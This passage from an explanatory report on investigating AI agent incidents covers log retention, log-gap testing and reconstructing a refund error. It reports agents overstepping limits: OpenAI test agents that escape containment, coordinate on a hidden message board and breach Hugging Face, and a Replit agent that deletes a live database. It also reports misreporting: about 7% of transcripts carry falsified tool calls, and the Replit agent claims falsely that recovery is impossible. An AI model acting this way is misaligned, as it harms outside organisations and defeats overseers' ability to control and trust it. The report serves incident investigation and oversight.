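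The delay lasts until somebody stops the deletion. If the shop discovers the leak on day 10 but takes five more days to decide whom to ask, it keeps only a quarter of the record, or 15 days.

Different records of the same event often expire at different times. If the shop deleted transcripts after a week, it would have none from the leak, even if other logs survived. For Claude, Anthropic keeps activity events such as sign-ins for six years. It keeps transcripts from employees' own computers for the period the customer has set for all its content, or for six years if the customer hasn't set one. If an organisation has enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, those transcripts last only 30 days. A year later, an investigator at a hospital with those settings could find that an employee had signed in, but not what the agent had done for her.

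Suppliers set some of these retention periods. According to Topedia, Microsoft keeps its log for 180 days, or up to 365 with a more expensive licence. Darinor's blog post *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps API records for 30 days by default and that some customers have terms under which it retains nothing. Customers who need records for longer have to copy them to their own storage before the supplier deletes them.

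Keeping everything forever is also unwise, because customers' data can leak from old logs as well as new ones, and records can be expensive in court. Office 365 IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot opened a file, the other side in a lawsuit may demand the file too. Anthropic's retention setting applies to the whole organisation, so if one regulated department needs a short period, every department gets it.

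### Tests that find gaps early

One way a company can look for gaps before an incident is to perform a known action and then check what the logs contain. Korman did this by accident. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes doing it deliberately in Copilot Studio, the product Microsoft's customers use to build their own agents.

Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours in case entries arrived late, then compared the audit log with Microsoft's list of events it should contain. Four kinds of event were missing, including changes to an agent's sign-in requirements and to its conversation logging. Someone could therefore have turned off an agent's conversation logging without leaving an audit log entry showing who did it.

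Datadog reported this on 2 September 2025 and confirmed in October that all four events were appearing. When it repeated the test in November, two no longer appeared reliably. Microsoft worked on another fix but told Datadog in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells security monitoring, so it benefits from reporting faults like this, but it published its method and a detailed timeline.

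The November result is the strongest reason to repeat such tests. Each test also needs several actions to detect an intermittent fault. If the software drops one event in ten at random, ten test actions will all appear in the log 35% of the time.

Testers who plant actions to check a log can miss gaps that only appear with actions they didn't think to try. If a company had asked Copilot the same routine question every morning in July 2025, the log might have passed the test every day, because whether the file name was missing depended on how Copilot composed the answer. Testers should therefore vary the request and check each field, as well as whether an entry exists. Even then, they can't plant an action in an agent they don't know about.

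Comparing counts between two systems covers real activity as well as tests. Suppose that on one day the payment system records 1,000 refunds under the support agent's login and the gateway records only 970. The other 30 may have taken another route, or the gateway may have failed to log them. The difference may also be harmless, for example if the two systems start a new day in different time zones. The comparison also provides the independent count needed to calculate coverage.

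The shop should compare the ID numbers of individual refunds as well as the totals. If the gateway missed 30 refunds but also logged 30 requests that the payment system refused, both systems would have 1,000 entries. Even if every refund matched, the comparison would not reveal actions that neither system records, such as look-ups, or fields missing from otherwise normal entries. In the Copilot case, the number of interactions would have looked right. Counting entries with no file name might have helped, but Copilot answers many questions without opening a file, so a blank file name is often correct.

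A similar comparison can find some unknown agents. The shop can list every login and key that its applications accepted in the past month and ask who owns each one. This should turn up a forgotten agent that has its own login, but not the buyer's assistant, which works under her name.

The third test is to rehearse an investigation. Someone picks a three-month-old refund from the bank statement and gives a colleague who had nothing to do with it an hour to find out who asked for it, who approved it and what the agent had read. This can reveal lost links, deleted transcripts and practical obstacles, such as a log that only one person has permission to open. If the Kubo team had tried to trace one harmless change in the agent's first week, it would have discovered both of its problems.

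Rehearsals take time, so a company may manage only one or two a month, and a fault that affects a small share of refunds could escape them for years. A colleague may also succeed because she remembers the case, so she should note any answer that didn't come from a record. A successful rehearsal shows only that the records exist and fit together. If the runtime logged the wrong photograph, she would find that photograph quickly and have no reason to doubt it.

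When a test finds a gap, fixing the software won't repair the entries it has already written. The company should add a dated note where investigators will see it, such as "Copilot entries before 18 August 2025 may omit file names."

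## Reconstructing an incident from incomplete records

A dated note like that is for whoever later has to work out what an agent did. That person will usually have only some of the records, won't yet know what is missing, and can easily lose more, for instance by restarting the agent before copying its session.

Suppose six weeks after the £620 refund, the shop asks the manufacturer to pay for the broken coffee machine. The manufacturer refuses because the photograph shows another company's machine. Finance has the refund number, R-2093, and asks an investigator how the shop came to pay. She should preserve the records, establish a timeline, match identities, list the effects of the agent's actions and work out what the agent had read before testing explanations. If she starts with an explanation, she is likely to look for records that fit it.

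### Preserving the records

The investigator first switches off anything that would delete or overwrite a record, such as the weekly deletion of transcripts. She then copies the payment entry, the gateway log, the approval, the ticket with its edit history, the photograph and the transcript. She also needs the refund rules as they stood on the day, the agent's standing instructions and any memory it had stored. Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* recommends recording the exact model version rather than "latest", which can refer to a different model a month later. For each copy, she notes who made it and when, and computes a hash to detect later changes. If a vendor holds some of the records, she should write to it on the same day.

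A late copy of the records is weaker evidence, as the largest public investigation of AI agents so far found. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had coordinated through an improvised message board inside one of OpenAI's internal systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation, carried out by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research.

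The researchers worked from a copy of the message board that OpenAI made on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board. The researchers saw no successful deletion and thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but they couldn't rule it out. OpenAI had no particular reason to copy the board earlier, because until 20 July it didn't know that its agents were involved.

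### Fixing a timeline

For the refund, the investigator lists every entry with its time, its source and how much she trusts the clock. She should mark each time as recorded or estimated. If the transcript doesn't show when the model received the photograph, she can at least place that event between two entries that do have times.

METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

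A timeline should also include what people knew and when. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to build one for the Hugging Face attack.

| Date in 2026 | Signal or record | What OpenAI's staff made of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still don't know about the board |
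| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the system that held the board | Responders find unauthorised administrator access, take the system offline and preserve its storage |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
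| 19 July | An alert reports unusual account activity | Staff link it to a test, but not yet to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Preserved files contain Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies match their records |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Staff at OpenAI had therefore seen related behaviour more than six weeks earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed these warnings or failed to act on them. That is fair, but the table makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because it omits the other alerts that staff handled in those weeks and its readers already know that an attack followed.

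The investigator should date her own conclusions too, because some of them will be wrong. OpenAI (2026) put dated updates on the same page as its original announcement of 21 July. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that silently changing the claims would be a failure of public reporting, but that such updates are not.

### Matching identities

The refund number R-2093 leads to the login "support-agent" and, through the gateway log, to task T-4471. The task leads to Maya's ticket and Daniel's approval. The investigator should write down which value supports each link, so that a colleague can reject one link without discarding the rest.

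OpenAI and Hugging Face had no common task identifier, but three values appeared in both companies' evidence. OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials they had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account on an outside storage service that OpenAI had already identified. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned that it was responsible through its request to replace the credentials. One shared credential could have been a coincidence, since it was exposed on the internet for anyone to find, but all three values together were strong evidence of a connection.

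Inside OpenAI, the login was less help because many test workloads shared one credential for the system that held the message board. The agents signed their messages with invented names, which METR's researchers had to interpret. The researchers took "PHASEONE" for a project stage and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The Hugging Face attack also doesn't fit a delegation chain. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, many of them building on messages from agents that had never given them an instruction. For outcomes like this, *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, suggests that investigators try to recover a network of interactions instead of a single chain. METR did some of this by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from one coordinating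 agent.

### Listing the effects

The list of effects should cover everything the agent changed, sent or disclosed, including things nobody has complained about. For task T-4471, it would contain the payment, the note on the ticket and the email to the customer. If the agent stored a memory such as "this customer's claims are reliable", the list should include that too. Companies seem to have trouble establishing these effects quickly. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. About 90% of the IT leaders surveyed were confident of finding a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much it had affected.

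In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They later found more to remove. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all workloads of the model family involved, but on 29 July they found another version running. Agents can also use what earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

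Investigators often report finding "no evidence" of an effect, but this means little if no log would have recorded it. For example, no log records look-ups in the shop's order system.

METR's researchers estimated how much they were missing by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the roughly 1,300 transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts lacked some activity, partly because the agents' computers had been reset, so they captured only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check provides the kind of independent count that the coverage measure needs, but only for activity that left a message, and METR found that agents had also communicated elsewhere.

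### Establishing what the agent had read

The transcript should contain the complaint, the photograph and the refund rules as the model received them. The investigator compares these with the originals, because the runtime may have shrunk the photograph until the brand name was illegible, retrieved an old version of the rules, or shortened the session before the model decided. She should also check the complaint for hidden text.

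An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that without a record of an agent's inputs, investigators can reconstruct what the agent did but not reliably establish what influenced it. Even a perfect record would show only that an input, such as a photograph, was available to the model, not that it made any difference.

### Testing rival explanations

By now the investigator may have several explanations for the mistaken refund. The agent may have misread the photograph. The photograph may never have reached the agent, perhaps because the upload failed, and the agent may have relied on the customer's description. The rules may not have required the agent to check the brand. Daniel may have noticed the mismatch and approved the refund anyway to keep a good customer. The investigator should write down what each explanation predicts before she looks further. If the upload failed, for instance,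 the transcript should contain an error message.

If the records don't show why the agent requested the refund, an investigator can rerun it with and without the photograph. Suppose it requests the refund in 15 of 20 runs with the photograph and 14 of 20 without it. The photograph then made little difference, and the agent probably relied on the complaint. The reruns show how the agent tends to behave, which is good evidence about why it requested the original refund, but not proof.

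METR could not rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was reasonable, but it prevented the best test of why the agents behaved as they did. To secure such a model and also learn why it acted as it did, a company needs an isolated environment where investigators can run it.

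The explanation of the attack changed as investigators got more records. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets that would let them pass a test. Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could infer this from what the agent did on its systems, but OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning. METR read that reasoning and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal answers. Written reasoning can omit real causes, so METR's conclusion is informed but not certain.

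METR's agreed scope did not cover why the models had learned to behave like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Where the refund inquiry stalls

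The shop's inquiry is much smaller, but one missing record can still stop it.

| Missing record | What the investigator cannot establish | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Any link between R-2093 and T-4471 | Which of two £620 refunds that morning belongs to the ticket | The customer's name or order number in the payment entry |
| Gateway log | Whether the runtime blocked an earlier request | The transcript, if it includes refusals |
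| Approval entry | Whether Daniel approved before the payment | A notification on his phone; his memory is weaker |
| Photograph | Whether the agent misread it | The customer's copy, which may be a different picture |
| Transcript | What the model received, and in what order | A rerun with the surviving inputs, which shows only what could have happened |
| That day's refund rules | Whether the refund was allowed | A backup, or the email that announced the rules |
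| Model version | Whether a rerun is a fair test | The vendor's records |

If only the transcript is missing, the investigator can still report that the support agent paid £620 for Maya's ticket after Daniel approved it, and that the photograph shows the wrong machine. That may be enough for finance to correct the accounts, but preventing the next mistake requires knowing whether an upload failed or the model couldn't distinguish two coffee machines, because those problems need different fixes.

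The missing link in the top row is probably the worst gap, because without that link the investigator may write a complete and convincing account of someone else's refund.

### When the agent's account disagrees with the records

Within seconds, an agent can usually produce an account of what it did, so people under pressure tend to ask for one. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. In posts at the time, he said the agent had deleted the application's live database although he had told it to change nothing. The agent wrote that it had panicked and that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway and got the data back.

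Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, so that part of the agent's account was true. Its claim about recovery was false, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the database by hand. An investigator could not use the agent's statement that it had panicked, because no record could confirm or refute it. The public evidence is the two men's posts, not the database's own log, but both say the deletion happened, and Masad had a strong reason to dispute it if it hadn't.

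A transcript is more reliable than an account written afterwards, but METR found that agents had worked out how to make a transcript record one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts, or roughly 90, contained tool calls falsified in this way. METR found only small tests that were easy to spot, but noted that successful tampering on a larger scale might leave no sign in the transcript. These agents had unusual skills and were trying to deceive a scoring program, so a refund agent is much less likely to falsify its transcript. For an important action, the investigator should still compare the transcript with the log of the system that received the command.

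An investigation can also go wrong if it uses AI agents to read the evidence. Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so its researchers had other AI agents analyse them, using about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. In one transcript, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description. The analysing agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another analysing agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR says its report probably contains errors it hasn't caught. A company that uses an agent to search its logs should have a person read every entry that the conclusion depends on.

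### Who held the evidence

METR's work was also limited because its researchers could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request datasets. The first dataset, about 285 transcripts, came from a search for signs of intrusion, which could easily miss agents that had used the board without joining the attack. After METR raised this problem, OpenAI supplied a much broader set.

OpenAI also set the dates. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all its transcripts date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports only the shorter period, starting on 7 July. Either way, the researchers did not examine the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every important removal.

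A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access US transport accident investigators get. The criticism is reasonable, since the company under investigation chose which questions outsiders could answer. But METR took no payment, published its limitations at length and got more data when it asked. Most companies that buy an agent from a vendor would struggle to get that much access.

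### Delay in discovery and delay in disclosure

A company may disclose an incident late because it was slow to discover it or because it waited to announce it. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover its agents' part in it, and one more day to announce it.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 while researching spending on medicines. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, learned of this only on 10 September, 84 days later. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) identifies the site as a Medicare statistics portal and adds that no personal medical information is believed to have been accessed.

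The two dates don't show how much of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew. The remedy is better monitoring if its staff found out on 9 September, but a firmer rule about whom to tell if they already knew in June. Either way, if Services Australia kept access logs for only 60 days, it would have had none left from 18 June and would have depended on OpenAI's records to find out which of its own files the agent had opened.

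Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations during tests. The earliest breach was in April, so at least 91 days passed before the announcement. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compares this announcement with OpenAI's and with one from the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August. The firm suggests that the legal questions are shifting from whether agents can affect outside systems to how organisations will establish authority, attribution and evidence when they do.

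The UK institute's case went much better. Its monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour of detection. That hour doesn't include whatever the agent did before anyone noticed. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts this with the Australian case to show the value of visibility. The contrast is useful but uneven, because the institute was watching its own test system, while the other agent was working on the open internet.

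Ordinary companies report times closer to the institute's. Trellix, which sells security software, surveyed 600 heads of information security, who said they take about seven hours to detect an insider incident, including those involving AI agents, and another eight to respond. These estimates can't include incidents that nobody detected, such as an agent opening the wrong files. In the same survey, 79% said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate.

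### What companies disclose

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October, all between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents (about 14) and named the exact model and version in 12% (about seven).

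The 70 days include both the time companies took to notice an incident and the time they took to disclose it, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from each. The other two figures measure what companies published, which may be less than they knew. A company could have identified the cause precisely and kept it private for legal reasons, so the 76% figure doesn't mean that 76% of investigations failed. Outsiders also can't repeat a test if the model version is missing.

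The ledger also leaves out every incident that never became public. If there were as many of these as incidents in the ledger, the median delay for all incidents would be at least as long as the ledger's longest delay. Recent incidents also lower the median, because one that began on 1 September could appear in the October ledger only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. Both effects suggest the true typical delay is longer than 70 days, although nobody can say by how much.

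The definition of an incident also matters. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a rival list from another vendor, separates cases in which an agent harmed someone from researchers' demonstrations that it could, and argues that totals combining the two are meaningless. Manifold's ledger ranges from escapes out of test environments to attacks on software suppliers. A shop can learn little about its own vendor from the delay in the escape cases. Manifold also benefits if buyers worry about undisclosed incidents, but others could easily check its counts against the public reports.

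Companies have some reasons to delay disclosing an incident. In IT Brew, Hal Lonas of the identity company Trulioo calls 70 days a long wait but accepts that a firm may need time to close a vulnerability. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti thinks a company may often need to tell its users before the public, which would help investigators more than a faster press release. Other delays come from how a company classifies the event. According to a vendor's comment in Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, OpenAI first treated one incident as a case of model misalignment rather than a security incident, so it became known only when researchers published their findings.

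A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed requiring its members to disclose certain agent incidents and preserve detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The proposal may lead to a common standard.

### Recovering authorship when only text survives

Sometimes an investigator has no logs at all, only a report or an email that several agents may have written. Nian and colleagues, in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a method called implicit execution tracing that hides each agent's identity in its choice of words. It works like this:

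1. Each agent has its own secret key, and a trusted auditor keeps a register of the keys.
2. A language model writes one token at a time, and gives every possible next token a score. The method raises some scores slightly and lowers others, in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding tokens.
3. The agent picks its next token from the adjusted scores. A reader notices nothing, but over a long passage the agent chooses the favoured tokens a little more often than chance.
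4. The auditor later takes the finished text and calculates how well each token fits each agent's pattern. She averages the results over a sliding window, because a single token proves nothing.
5. Where the best-fitting agent changes, she marks a boundary, and she assigns each section to the agent whose pattern fits it best.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. Random guessing among four equally active agents would get 25%, and ordinary language models given only the text got about 30% with four agents. The strongest competing methods, which also hide a signal in the text, got between 74% and 83%, so this method's advantage over them is modest. The adjusted scores did not significantly change accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, though only one small model was tested.

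Finding out which agent caused a failure is much harder. With complete transcripts, the procedures that used tracing named the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. With the agents' names removed, they were right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4% for procedures without tracing. Tracing therefore helps when names are missing, but an investigator who relied on it to assign blame would still be wrong about three times in four.

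Somebody has to build the method into every agent before the incident. A shop that rents a model from a supplier usually can't do this, because the supplier controls how the model picks its tokens. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal, and the design doesn't cover agents that try to remove or forge it. The support agent's note, "Machine arrived broken, refund issued", is also probably too short for the averages to be reliable.

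More fundamentally, the signal exists only in text that an agent wrote. No agent composed the payment entry for R-2093, which contains an amount and a reference number from the payment system. If the agent opened 400 customers' orders and wrote nothing about them, there is no text to examine. Tracing could help show which agent wrote a misleading incident review, but not who asked for the review or what the agent did beforehand.

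### Whether gaps surface only during a reconstruction

Vendors and investigators often suggest that companies discover gaps in their records only when they have to reconstruct an incident. Several cases fit this, including those of Kubo and METR. The Kubo team found out what its log omitted when it needed the missing information. When METR tried to put events in order, it discovered that its transcripts lacked times for individual actions.

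People also find gaps in logs when they aren't investigating an incident. Korman noticed that file names were missing from Microsoft's Copilot log while generating test entries for a product, and Datadog found missing events by looking for them. Public cases overrepresent gaps found during incidents, because companies publish incident reports that mention the gaps that got in the way, whereas a company that finds a missing field during a routine test will normally fix it without telling anyone.

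The Hugging Face attack supports the claim less well than it first seems to. Monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and responders who followed up the June alert recognised the message board, but the leaders of incident response still did not know it existed. The information was in OpenAI's records, and some employees knew it, weeks before the attack. Somebody had to tell the people who could stop the tests, and a fuller log would not have done that.
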